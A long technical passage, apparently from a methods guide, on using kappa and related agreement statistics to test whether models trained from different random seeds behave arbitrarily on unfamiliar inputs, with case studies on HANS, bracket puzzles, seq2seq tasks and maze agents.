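Khurana and colleagues left seed 0 out of their main analysis after seeing that its accuracy was well below the published figure for ALBERT. They then trained five more seeds, found none that did as badly, and reported results with and without seed 0. The exclusion still affected the conclusion about weight averaging. With seed 0 included, the apparent benefit was 0.04 in both the smaller and the larger set. Without seed 0, the benefit tripled in the smaller set and nearly halved in the larger one.

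There are reasonable arguments for both keeping and excluding a run with 91% accuracy. It has clearly learned the task, since guessing would score about 50%, and a developer who trains only once might end up with it. But disagreement is evidence of underspecification only if the runs do about equally well on familiar data. A researcher who decides whether to keep the run after seeing the kappas is in effect choosing the result.

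Researchers should therefore write down the exclusion rule before training starts and base it only on in-distribution scores. For example, they might exclude any run that scores more than two percentage points below the median. Out-of-distribution behaviour can't be grounds for exclusion, because the test measures it. Researchers should also report how many runs the rule removed and give kappa with and without them.

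Another option is to train every run to the same in-distribution score. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, stopped training each of ten digit classifiers once it reached 99.4% accuracy, and the standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points. They then took 100 test images and tried to prove, for each classifier, that no tiny change to an image could alter its answer. The share of images for which they could prove this had a standard deviation of 28.9 points across seeds. Yang and Park compared 266 of their networks when each first reached the same loss, a measure of error during training, and out-of-distribution accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. Runs matched in this way can therefore still differ widely, but some train for longer than others.

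Le and Cao also warn against keeping only the best seed. They argue that this treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that a seed that does well by chance may not do well again. On a second dataset, where the task was to spot frost in images of Mars, the correlation between a run's results on two halves of the test images was as low as 0.31.

### Which inputs to use

A low kappa on unfamiliar inputs is little evidence by itself that unfamiliarity causes the disagreement, because the runs may disagree just as much on familiar inputs. Every test needs an in-distribution control, a set of familiar held-out inputs that the same runs answer in the same format. The important figure is the difference between the kappas on the two sets.

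The control and the out-of-distribution set should have similar mixes of answers, because the mix affects kappa. In the earlier model, runs that are independently right 90% of the time had a kappa of 0.64 when each answer was correct for half the inputs. If one answer is correct for 90% of the inputs, kappa is only 0.39, although raw agreement is 82% in both cases. Kappa would therefore drop sharply between a balanced control and a lopsided out-of-distribution set even if the runs were equally reliable on both. Balancing the correct answers helps, but the column totals also need checking, because chance agreement depends on the answers the runs actually give.

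The out-of-distribution inputs should be ones where plausible rules that fit the training data give different answers. If the rules all give the same answers, the runs will agree no matter which rule each has learned. Li and colleagues built their bracket puzzle around this idea. In training, valid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were correctly nested, like (()()), while invalid strings met neither condition. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. The test set contained 1,000 strings like )( with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, which a network would label valid if it counted and invalid if it checked the nesting.

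All 270 networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 networks answered "valid" every time and 28 answered "invalid" at least 90% of the time. Another 18 called a string valid if it began with an opening bracket, a rule that the test was not designed around. The researchers could identify this rule because they compared answers string by string instead of looking only at accuracy.

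This test set works well for identifying rules but badly for kappa, because each rule gives the same answer to every string. In the earlier example, red squares were labelled A and blue circles B. Suppose eight runs out of ten go by colour and two go by shape. If the test contains only blue squares, every input gets two votes for A and eight for B, and kappa is −0.11, the lowest value possible with ten runs. If half the inputs are red circles, those get eight votes for A and two for B, and kappa rises to 0.29. Raw agreement is 64% in both cases. Including both kinds of input helps when one rule is more common, but if the runs split five to five, kappa is −0.11 either way. Raw agreement and vote shares are therefore worth reporting alongside kappa. The bracket puzzle has no opposite kind of input, because every correctly nested string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

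When there are more than two plausible rules, a researcher can test every combination of features. Tartaglini and colleagues trained some models on pairs of objects that matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three. They tested the models on all eight combinations of matching and differing features. A model that used only colour would answer "same" whenever the colours matched and never otherwise. One of their models, pretrained on labelled photographs, answered "same" for 34% of pairs that matched only in colour, 2% that matched only in shape and 1% that matched only in texture. When colour and one other feature matched, it answered "same" for 81% or 82% of pairs. Colour clearly mattered most, but no single-feature rule explains these answers.

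### Why each type of input needs its own kappa

Pooling different types of input can hide a type on which the runs' answers are random. For example, a test might have 1,000 inputs and two equally common answers. If all the runs agree on 800 inputs, and each run independently picks either answer with equal probability on the other 200, raw agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.8. That looks reassuring, but kappa on the 200 inputs alone is zero.

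Pooling different types of input can also produce a positive kappa when kappa is zero within each type. Suppose each run randomly answers A 90% of the time on one type of input and 10% of the time on another, and otherwise answers B, regardless of anything else about the input. Kappa is zero within each type, but if the two types are equally common, the pooled kappa is 0.64 because all the runs distinguish one type from the other.

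Khurana and colleagues reported kappa separately for a dozen types of test sentence, using nine runs. With ordinary training, it ranged from −0.09, for reviews in which they had changed a name, to 0.58, for statements about film genres. Sentences that negated something positive had a kappa of only 0.03. The high figure for genres partly reflects a shared mistake, since all the runs misclassified sentences that called a horror film terrifying. These kappas were calculated from whether each run made a mistake or changed its answer, rather than from the answers themselves, so some of the values near zero may only mean that mistakes were rare. Each type also needs enough examples. Two of their types had only 14 and 22, and no run with ordinary training made a mistake on either.

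### Answers or mistakes

The earlier calculation with right/wrong marks showed that a test for arbitrary behaviour needs the answers themselves. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses the marks for a different purpose. It introduced a measure called error consistency to investigate whether two systems, such as a neural network and a person, use similar strategies to recognise objects. If they do, they should tend to get the same images wrong.

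Error consistency is Cohen's kappa applied to the marks. If two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make mistakes independently, their marks match with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This replaces chance agreement in the usual kappa formula, and the fraction of inputs on which the marks actually match replaces raw agreement.

Two systems that are each right 90% of the time would have matching marks on 82% of inputs by chance. If their marks match on 91%, error consistency is 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets error consistency as the fraction of inputs on which one system copies the other's mark, assuming the two are equally accurate and otherwise independent.

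Error consistency counts two wrong answers as a match, even if they are different. Suppose a task has 16 possible answers, and two runs are right on the same half of the inputs and guess among the 15 wrong answers on the other half. Their answers on that other half are almost entirely arbitrary, and the runs give the same answer on only 53% of all inputs, but their error consistency is 1, the maximum.

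The results of Geirhos and colleagues also show why error consistency is a poor substitute for agreement on answers. Average error consistency between 16 image classifiers with different architectures was 0.45 on ordinary photographs, 0.67 on silhouettes and 0.62 on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The higher values show only that the classifiers tended to fail on the same altered images, not that their answers were less arbitrary.

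*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* points out that the possible range of error consistency also depends on the difference between the two systems' accuracies, and that it is undefined when both systems are perfect. For example, if one run is right on 90% of inputs and another on 70%, they can be both right or both wrong on at most 80% of inputs, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.41.

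Marking answers right or wrong also requires reliable labels. Khurana and colleagues dropped two types of negated sentence from their main analysis because the correct label was sometimes unclear. For example, a sentence that negates something negative might be positive or neutral. A table of the answers themselves could have included these sentences, and ambiguous inputs are a natural place to look for arbitrary behaviour.

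### Turning behaviour and text into categories

Kappa needs a fixed list of categories, and the choice of list affects the result. Geirhos and colleagues gave people 16 options, such as "dog" and "car", and converted the networks' 1,000 classes to the same 16 by averaging the probabilities of the classes in each group. Two networks that name different breeds for the same dog disagree under the original classes but agree under the broader ones. Either list may be reasonable, depending on whether the breed matters in practice, but all runs and the control should use the same one.

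For an agent, the category can be the outcome where plausible rules lead to different behaviour. In the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, suitable categories would be "reached the line first", "reached the gem first" and "reached neither in time". Dropping attempts in the last category would hide runs whose agents got lost. Every agent should start from the same positions in the same mazes. If agents choose their actions partly at random, two attempts by the same agent can differ, which would look like disagreement between seeds. To avoid this, the researcher can have each agent always take its most probable action, or repeat each attempt and record the most common outcome. The same applies to models that generate text.

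Sometimes only a small part of each output text needs to be compared. Li and colleagues also trained 79 language models to turn statements into questions. In the training data, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front always gave the right question. For a sentence like "The dog that can bark will sleep", the first rule gives a question beginning with "can" and the second gives one beginning with "will". The first word is therefore enough to distinguish the rules, and a third category can hold any other output.

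Longer answers need a person or another model to sort them, which adds disagreement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic methods on the same texts. Each method judged whether language models' written reasoning was faithful to how they reached their answers. One classed about 83% of cases as faithful and the other about 70%. Cohen's kappa between the methods ranged from 0.06 to 0.42, depending on the type of case.

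Sorting errors can make consistent runs look arbitrary. If all the runs give the same answer to each input but word it differently, and the answers fall into two equally common categories, a sorting method that independently misplaces 10% of them lowers kappa from 1 to 0.64. Before trusting a low kappa, a researcher should have a second person or method sort a sample of the outputs. Using one method throughout makes the comparison with the control fairer, but its error rate may still be higher on unfamiliar inputs, so the sample should include outputs from both the unfamiliar and the control inputs.

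### A checklist for the design

Before training:

- State whether the seeds cover pretraining or only fine-tuning, and keep all other settings the same.
- Train at least ten runs, or more if rare behaviour matters.
- Write down an exclusion rule based only on in-distribution scores.
- List the plausible rules and build inputs on which they give different answers, in both directions if possible.
- Prepare an in-distribution control with a similar mix of answers.
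- Fix the categories, including one for outputs that fit nowhere else.

After training:

- Save every run's answer to every input, so that other measures remain possible.
- Check a sample of the sorting if the outputs are free text.
- Report kappa, raw agreement and vote shares for each type of input, with and without any excluded runs.

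## Putting error bars on kappa and handling lopsided answers

Even a well-designed test can give a misleading kappa if the runs nearly always give the same answer. Suppose each of ten runs answers B on its own random 1% of the inputs and A on the rest. Two runs then match with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%. But two answers drawn at random from all runs and inputs also match about 98% of the time, so kappa is about 0. Ten runs that chose between A and B by coin flip would also have a kappa of about 0, though any two of them would match about 50% of the time.

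Feinstein and Cicchetti described this fault in 1990, and Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, lists it among kappa's well-documented deficiencies. For example, if ten runs all answer A to a thousand inputs, kappa is undefined. Changing one of those 10,000 votes to B makes kappa −0.0001, even though the runs' behaviour is almost perfectly systematic.

Kappa depends on how much the vote share varies between inputs, and random slips produce almost no variation. If one run answers B, another run is no more likely than usual to answer B on the same input. Kappa therefore correctly shows that the rare B answers are arbitrary, but it is a poor guide to the other 99% of the answers.

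Kappa can be high even when answers are lopsided. If all ten runs answered B to the same ten inputs and A to the other 990, kappa would be 1. But a handful of inputs then determines the result. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example of two examiners making a yes/no judgement about each of 60 eyes. They agreed on yes for 52 and no for one, and disagreed on seven, so kappa was 0.18. Changing the agreed cases to 27 yes and 26 no, with the same seven disagreements, raises kappa to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that, for two equally accurate raters, the distortion becomes noticeable once one answer is correct for more than about 60% of cases.

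### Two people and a language model

The transport study mentioned earlier, *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models*, shows the same effect in real data. Its raters, two people and one language model, each judged 96 papers. The researchers ran the model ten times and compared each run's answers with those of the same two people. The kappas of 0.36 and 0.49 are averages over these ten comparisons, so they don't measure agreement between the model's runs.

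The percentages also need care. The published 92% and 69% count only papers on which all three raters agreed, whereas kappa uses agreement between pairs. In the study's main comparison, average pairwise agreement was 94% on whether a paper shared a data repository and 80% on whether it cited its data. Chance agreement was 0.91 and 0.58, and kappa was 0.40 and 0.52. (The earlier estimates of chance agreement, 0.87 and 0.38, treated the three-way percentages as pairwise ones and were too low.)

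The lower kappa reflects a real problem that is not visible in the 92% agreement. One person found a repository in eight papers and the other in three, but they agreed on only two. Nearly all of their agreement came from papers where neither saw a repository. The researchers blame the disagreement on ambiguity in the definition.

### Kappa across seeds on HANS

In the master's thesis *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) applied Fleiss' kappa to training runs on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Diender fine-tuned 30 copies of RoBERTa, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the output layer, and compared them with the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues.

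On the in-distribution test, kappa was 0.76 for BERT and 0.63 for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa was slightly more accurate (86% compared with 84%). Diender describes these kappas as covering all predictions, but they seem to measure agreement on whether each prediction was right or wrong. When at least one of two BERT runs was wrong on an example, both were typically wrong about two-thirds of the time. At 84% accuracy, both were therefore wrong on about 13% of examples and exactly one was wrong on about 6%, which gives a right/wrong kappa of 0.76. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives 0.61, close to the reported 0.63. If the three labels are about equally common, kappa on the labels themselves would be roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for either model.

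The out-of-distribution test was HANS, where a shortcut gives the right answer on half of the sentence pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. Its three shortcuts are to judge that the second sentence follows from the first if it reuses words from the first (lexical overlap), is an unbroken stretch of it (subsequence), or is a complete grammatical unit of it (constituent). Within each half the correct answer never changes, so kappa is the same whether it is computed on the answers or on whether they were correct. The last column below gives the raw agreement implied by each reported kappa and the average accuracy.

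| HANS items, RoBERTa runs | Mean accuracy | Reported kappa | Implied raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, shortcut right | 96% | 0.268 | 95% |
| Subsequence, shortcut right | 99% | 0.105 | 99% |
| Constituent, shortcut right | 98% | 0.376 | 98% |
| Lexical overlap, shortcut wrong | 67% | 0.634 | 84% |
| Subsequence, shortcut wrong | 22% | 0.875 | 96% |
| Constituent, shortcut wrong | 27% | 0.873 | 95% |

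The items with the highest raw agreement have the lowest kappa. On the subsequence items where the shortcut works, the runs almost always gave the same, correct answer, so the kappa of 0.105 reflects only their scattered mistakes. Diender cautions that these mistakes were very uncommon, but argues that their number doesn't affect kappa. However, kappa corrects for chance agreement, which makes it highly sensitive to how common each answer is.

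The two highest kappas are doubtful for another reason. The gap between two runs' accuracies sets a minimum on how often they disagree, and so a maximum on kappa, as it does for error consistency. When accuracies are normally distributed, those of two runs differ on average by about 1.13 times the standard deviation.

The thesis gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy for each of the five sentence types among the subsequence items where the shortcut fails. The standard deviations average 0.044, so two runs must disagree on at least 5.0% of these items, assuming that the types are equally common. With a mean accuracy of 22.2%, chance disagreement is 2 × 0.222 × 0.778, or 34.5%. The ceiling is therefore

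κ ≤ 1 − 0.050/0.345 ≈ 0.86

The reported value is 0.875. For the constituent items, the ceiling is about 0.83 and the reported value is 0.873. Rounding in the published accuracies could just about explain the first discrepancy but not the second. Kappa could reach the ceiling only if, within each sentence type, a weaker run made every mistake of a stronger run plus some more. Two of the BERT figures also exceed their estimated ceilings, but rounding could explain one excess and just about explain the other.

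 Those two are therefore weaker evidence of an error in the calculation.

The difference between the two halves of HANS would remain after a modest correction, but it still doesn't show that RoBERTa's answers were more arbitrary where the shortcut works.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to report raw agreement and the proportion of each answer beside kappa. A reader who sees "kappa 0, raw agreement 98%, answer A 99%" can tell that the runs nearly always gave the same answer. Agreement can also be reported separately for each answer. In the transport study, when one person saw a repository, the other also saw one 36% of the time, but when one saw none, the other agreed 96% of the time. The drawback is that no single number then summarises the result. With more than two answers, *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises checking the kappa for each answer, since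 the overall kappa can hide a problem with one of them.

Another remedy is to balance the inputs, as *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends for reliability studies. But balanced inputs can still produce lopsided votes, as they did on HANS, where the runs answered "yes, it follows" to most items. And if 95% of real inputs call for answer A, a kappa from an evenly balanced test doesn't directly describe the model's everyday use.

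A researcher can instead change the formula for chance agreement. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced a coefficient called AC1 for this purpose. With K possible answers, its chance agreement is

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (K − 1)

For two answers this is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when the answers are balanced and approaches 0 when one answer dominates. Kappa's chance agreement instead rises from 0.5 towards 1. A simpler alternative fixes chance agreement at 1/K, whatever the runs answer. With two answers, its coefficient is 2 × raw agreement − 1.

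| Case | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 | Fixed chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always A, with 10% random slips | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Always A, with 1% random slips | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Transport papers: repository shared | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Transport papers: data cited | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Both alternatives separate the coin-flippers from the runs that nearly always answer A, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that AC1 hardly changed as the answers became more lopsided. But AC1 gives the runs in the second row 0.78 even though they ignore the input entirely. A high AC1 can therefore mean either that the inputs determine the answers or only that every run favours the same answer whatever the input.

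Another weakness of the fixed chance level is that it depends on the number of categories listed. With a raw agreement of 0.82, the coefficient is 0.64 for two categories, but adding eight that no run uses raises it to 0.80. For a fixed number of categories, the coefficient only rescales raw agreement, so it adds no information.

For a test of arbitrary behaviour, reporting raw agreement and the answer proportions alongside kappa seems more useful than replacing kappa with another coefficient. Kappa measures whether differences between inputs explain differences between answers.

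### Testing against chance

A permutation test checks whether a kappa could have arisen from runs that ignore the inputs. The researcher shuffles each run's answers among the inputs independently and recomputes kappa. Shuffling keeps each run's proportion of A and B but removes any link between the answers and the inputs. After 10,000 repetitions, the p-value is the fraction of shuffled kappas at least as high as the real one.

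*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* uses a related test for two classifiers, based on simulation instead of shuffling. The simulated classifiers are independent and have accuracies close to those observed, allowing for the uncertainty in those accuracies. The test counts how often their error consistency is at least as far from zero as the real value.

Beating chance is a low bar. With two possible answers and runs that ignore the inputs, the standard deviation of kappa is approximately

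√(2 / (N·R(R − 1)))

For ten runs and a thousand independent inputs, the standard error is 0.005, so even a kappa of 0.01 would be statistically significant. That would rule out pure guessing, but almost every answer would still depend on the seed.

The shuffling method also determines what the test can detect. In the earlier example, the runs distinguished two types of input but otherwise answered at random. Shuffling across the whole set would give a tiny p-value, whereas shuffling only within each type would correctly find no sign that the runs distinguish between inputs of the same type.

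### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is usually more useful than a p-value, particularly for lopsided answers, where kappa is unstable. When the transport researchers repeated their analysis ten times, the standard deviation was 0.003 for the three-way agreement on repositories but 0.037 for kappa.

The usual way to put error bars on kappa is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample from the data with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* does this for pairs of classifiers by resampling the inputs. In its simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, and the paper recommends at least 1,000. It also recommends accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%, because a small sample of nearly perfect answers can push the estimate towards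 zero.

These intervals changed how published results could be interpreted. When the paper reanalysed a comparison between people and 52 image models, people were still more consistent with each other than with the models, but each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. In another benchmark, any of the top ten models could have ranked second.

Resampling only the inputs is not enough for a test across seeds. In the earlier example of eight colour runs and two shape runs, every blue square gets the same split of votes, so every resample has the same raw agreement and the interval has zero width. But another ten seeds might all give colour runs, which would raise raw agreement to 100%. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), a study of text classification, resamples only its examples and states that its intervals don't cover variation from training.

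Resampling individual answers wrongly treats each one as an independent draw, even though many answers share a run or a text. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) resamples this way for Krippendorff's alpha, with repeated runs of one prompt as the raters.

The inputs may not be independent either. HANS builds its sentences from templates, and a run that gets one sentence wrong will often get others with the same structure wrong. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) dealt with the same problem in repeated measurements of the same people by resampling people instead of single measurements. A test set built from templates should likewise be resampled by template.

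Suppose a thousand inputs come from 20 templates, with 50 inputs each, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.5. For estimating an average, they provide only as much information as about 39 independent inputs, since 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39. A confidence interval calculated as if all thousand were independent would be about five times too narrow.

A bootstrap for the seed test can therefore work as follows:

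1. Draw as many runs as there were originally, with replacement.
2. Draw templates with replacement, keeping all the inputs from each. Do this separately for the control and the out-of-distribution set, or draw single inputs if there are no templates.
3. Compute kappa on both sets with the same drawn runs, and take the difference.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the middle 95% of both kappas and of the difference.

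In step 3, some runs will appear more than once in a resample, and a run always agrees with its own copy. With ten runs, a tenth of the pairs in a typical resample are such copies, which would raise a kappa of 0.40 to about 0.46, or to 0.52 with five runs. The calculation of raw agreement should leave these pairs out.

Even then, a bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of runs. Ten draws with replacement from ten runs include six or seven different runs on average, and behaviour that none of the original runs showed can't appear in a resample. With few runs, it helps to recompute kappa with each run left out in turn, which shows whether the result depends on a single run. Five templates are similarly too few for a reliable interval, so it is better to show the result for each template.

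Formulas are faster than the bootstrap but easy to misuse. Geirhos and colleagues warn that many publications still use Cohen's original interval for the two-rater kappa, even though later work showed it to be wrong. The standard error that Fleiss published in 1971 assumes no agreement beyond chance, so it can be used to test whether agreement exceeds chance but not to build a confidence interval. Gwet derives a variance for Fleiss' kappa that doesn't need this assumption, but it treats the runs as fixed and so covers only the uncertainty from the choice of inputs.

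### Why verbal scales give no threshold

Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch chose these boundaries by personal judgement, without evidence. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives a rival scale and points out that how much agreement is enough depends on the use.

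For training runs, the labels can be misleading. Diender used them to call RoBERTa's agreement "slight" on subsequence items where the runs gave the same answer about 99% of the time, and "almost perfect" on items where they agreed less often. The label can also change with the mix of inputs, even when the runs stay the same. In an earlier example, a more lopsided set of inputs lowered kappa from 0.64 to 0.39, which would turn "substantial" agreement into "fair".

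A threshold has to come from the application. It is easier to set one on raw disagreement than on kappa, because raw disagreement estimates how often a retrained model would give a different answer. A developer might tolerate 5% disagreement when sorting holiday photographs but not when deciding which patients see a doctor first. A narrower question is whether unfamiliar inputs make answers more arbitrary, which can be tested by comparing the runs' kappa on those inputs with their kappa on the in-distribution control. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the test has not shown that answers are more arbitrary on unfamiliar inputs.

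## Interpreting low agreement: guessing, competing rules or failed runs

Even when both answers are equally common, kappa can be low on unfamiliar inputs because the runs are guessing, because they are following competing rules, or because some of them failed to train. Each cause calls for a different response, but kappa alone can't distinguish them.

With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (2 × raw agreement) − 1. Raw agreement is an average over all pairs of runs, so very different patterns of answers can have the same raw agreement. The table shows six ways in which ten runs might answer a large test. Two rules are "opposite" if they give different answers to every input.

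| What the ten runs do | Kappa | Agreement between pairs of runs | Votes on a single input |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flip coins | about 0 | about 50% for every pair | scattered around 5–5 |
| Split 5–5 between opposite rules | −0.11 | 100% within a group, 0% between groups | always 5–5 |
| Split 8–2 between opposite rules | 0.29 | 100% within a group, 0% between groups | always 8–2 |
| Each is right 77% of the time, independently | about 0.29 | about 64% for every pair | scattered around 8–2 |
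| All agree on 29% of inputs and flip coins on the rest | about 0.29 | about 64% for every pair | 10–0, or scattered around 5–5 |
| Six follow the same rule and four flip coins | about 0.33 | 100% among the six, about 50% otherwise | between 6–4 and 10–0 |

Three of these rows have a kappa of 0.29, but only one of them involves competing rules. A split can also give the same kappa as coin-flipping. If nine runs divide six to three between opposite rules, 18 of the 36 pairs of runs always agree and the other 18 never do, so kappa is 0. A kappa well below zero, such as −0.11, does point to a split, because coin flips rarely move kappa more than 0.01 from zero with ten runs and a thousand inputs.

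### Three checks on the saved answers

The table of votes doesn't record which run gave which answer, so the following checks use each run's saved answers:

1. Calculate how often each pair of runs gives the same answer, and arrange the results in a matrix with similar runs next to each other. Competing rules appear as blocks of runs that agree among themselves but not with the other block. A run that agrees with no other may have failed to train, or it may be the only one following its rule.
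2. Check whether each run is consistent across equivalent inputs, which differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as blue squares of different sizes. A run that follows a rule gives nearly all of them the same answer, whereas a coin-flipping run matches itself on only half the pairs. A run that always answers A would also pass, so the check needs some inputs that should get the other answer under any plausible rule. In the earlier example, red circles would do.
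3. Write down the answers that each candidate rule would give, and compare every run with them. A consistent run that matches none of the candidates is probably following a rule that nobody has listed.

On a small test set, runs can appear to form groups by chance. Two runs that guess by coin flip will usually agree on 47% to 53% of 1,000 inputs, but on 34% to 66% of 40 inputs. Clustering software also returns groups even when none exist. One safeguard is to form the groups using half of the inputs, then check on the other half that runs in the same group still agree more with each other than with runs outside it.

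The unexpected rule in the bracket puzzle of Li and colleagues shows why the list of candidates shouldn't exclude every rule that fails on the training data. They plotted each network by its output probabilities on the unfamiliar strings, so that similar networks appeared close together. The networks that judged strings by the first bracket formed their own cluster. This rule gets half of the invalid familiar strings wrong, so networks that scored at least 99% on familiar data can't have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks picked up the rule early in training and then learned to suppress it on familiar inputs only.

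### The hundred BERT runs on HANS

McCoy, Min and Linzen trained their 100 BERT runs on natural language inference, the task of labelling how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. In their training set, MNLI, the premise may imply the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were relying on words shared by the two sentences. They found 2,158 training examples that supported this shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut. The training data therefore did little to rule out the shortcut.

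They built HANS to find out which models use such shortcuts. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. Nearly any noun in its vocabulary is a plausible subject or object of any verb, so a model can't succeed by ruling out implausible events, such as a book reading a student.

On MNLI, McCoy and colleagues found that pairs of their 100 runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. If the three labels are about equally common, that is a kappa of about 0.90. The runs differed most on the HANS templates where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and doesn't follow from it.

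| Sentence type | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

These figures rule out the simplest form of guessing. If every run had the same 19% chance of being right on each swapped sentence, accuracy over 1,000 sentences would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation was 17 points, so the runs had learned systematically different things.

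They hadn't split cleanly into two rules either. A run that only counted shared words would score 0% on swapped sentences, and a run that reliably distinguished subjects from objects would score 100%. Some runs did score 0%, but the best scored 66%, so it still gave different answers to sentences with the same structure. The runs seem to have followed the shortcut to different degrees. (On passives there was almost no disagreement to explain, because nearly every run was wrong.)

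Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups among the same 100 runs. They blended the weights of two runs in different proportions and measured the error of each blend on familiar data. For some pairs, the error rose well above that of either run. They used the size of this rise, or barrier, as the distance between two runs, then grouped the runs by these distances using spectral clustering.

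This produced two groups. Runs in the smaller group treated a sentence largely as an unordered set of words. Runs in the larger group relied more on structure and did better on rearranged sentences, but they were more likely to treat a premise as implying any complete clause inside it. Neither group had simply learned the task better. The boundary between the groups was gradual, and runs close to it behaved a little like the other group.

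The same procedure works if the distance is how often two runs give different answers, which takes less compute and doesn't require access to the weights. But a network's internals can show which group it belongs to before anyone tests it on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the internal representations of these BERT runs on familiar sentences and found that the two groups differed mainly in the later layers.

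In the bracket puzzle, Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings from what it attended to in familiar ones. Networks with attention patterns that tracked nesting errors usually followed the nesting rule. But removing the most common of these patterns made the networks follow that rule more often, so the pattern predicted the behaviour without causing it.

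### Runs with different strengths

Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, used a much simpler task. Each of 40 input symbols has its own set of output symbols, and a network must replace every input symbol with three symbols from that symbol's set. They trained 50 networks, differing only in their seed, on the same 100,000 sequences of five to ten symbols with no repeats. A network that had learned only which outputs belong to which input should also handle repeated symbols and shorter or longer sequences.

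| Test inputs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.03 points |
| Repeated symbols | 45.7% | 99.9% | 86.7% | 13.4 points |
| 1–4 symbols | 32.8% | 96.4% | 64.4% | 18.6 points |
| 11–15 symbols | 0.2% | 97.6% | 32.1% | 20.6 points |

Each test had 2,000 inputs, so if all the networks had been equally likely to succeed on every input, the standard deviations would have been about 1 point or less.

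Scores on long sequences and repeated symbols had a correlation of −0.71 across the 50 seeds, so the networks that did badly on one test were not simply worse trained. The network with the best score on long sequences (97.6%) had the worst score on repeated symbols (45.7%). Another got 99.9% on repeated symbols and 1.4% on long sequences. No network did well on every test, and the best average over the three unfamiliar tests was 79.5%.

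This pattern suggests that the networks learned different unwanted behaviours from the training data, such as a dependence on length, but Weber and colleagues didn't identify them. Accuracy can't identify them, and neither can kappa on the raw outputs, because each input has many valid outputs and two correct networks will often give different ones. Sorting the outputs into categories such as "correct", "too short" and "symbol from the wrong set" would show whether the networks fail in the same way.

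The differences remained even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate and dropout rate on inputs with repeated symbols and unusual lengths, averaging the results over several seeds.

### Colour and shape in the maze

The maze study of Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with a result from Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained agents to reach a yellow line and then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem, apparently because they had learned the goal's colour rather than its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the agents saw the maze at such low resolution that the line was invisible about half the time. They therefore built a simpler version with a five-by-five maze, no dead ends and clearly visible objects. Training an agent took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over ten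 million episodes.

Each agent ran through the same 1,000 new mazes, with a record kept of which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent took about four steps on average and a random one about 96. The number of steps helps separate failed runs from competing rules, because an agent that heads straight for the "wrong" object has learned to navigate, while one that wanders has not.

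The first 100 agents differed only in the seed, which set their initial weights and training mazes. They split between the green line and the yellow gem. When the line was red instead of green, most went for the gem, though several showed no preference and still moved competently. When the line was blue, some agents got lost.

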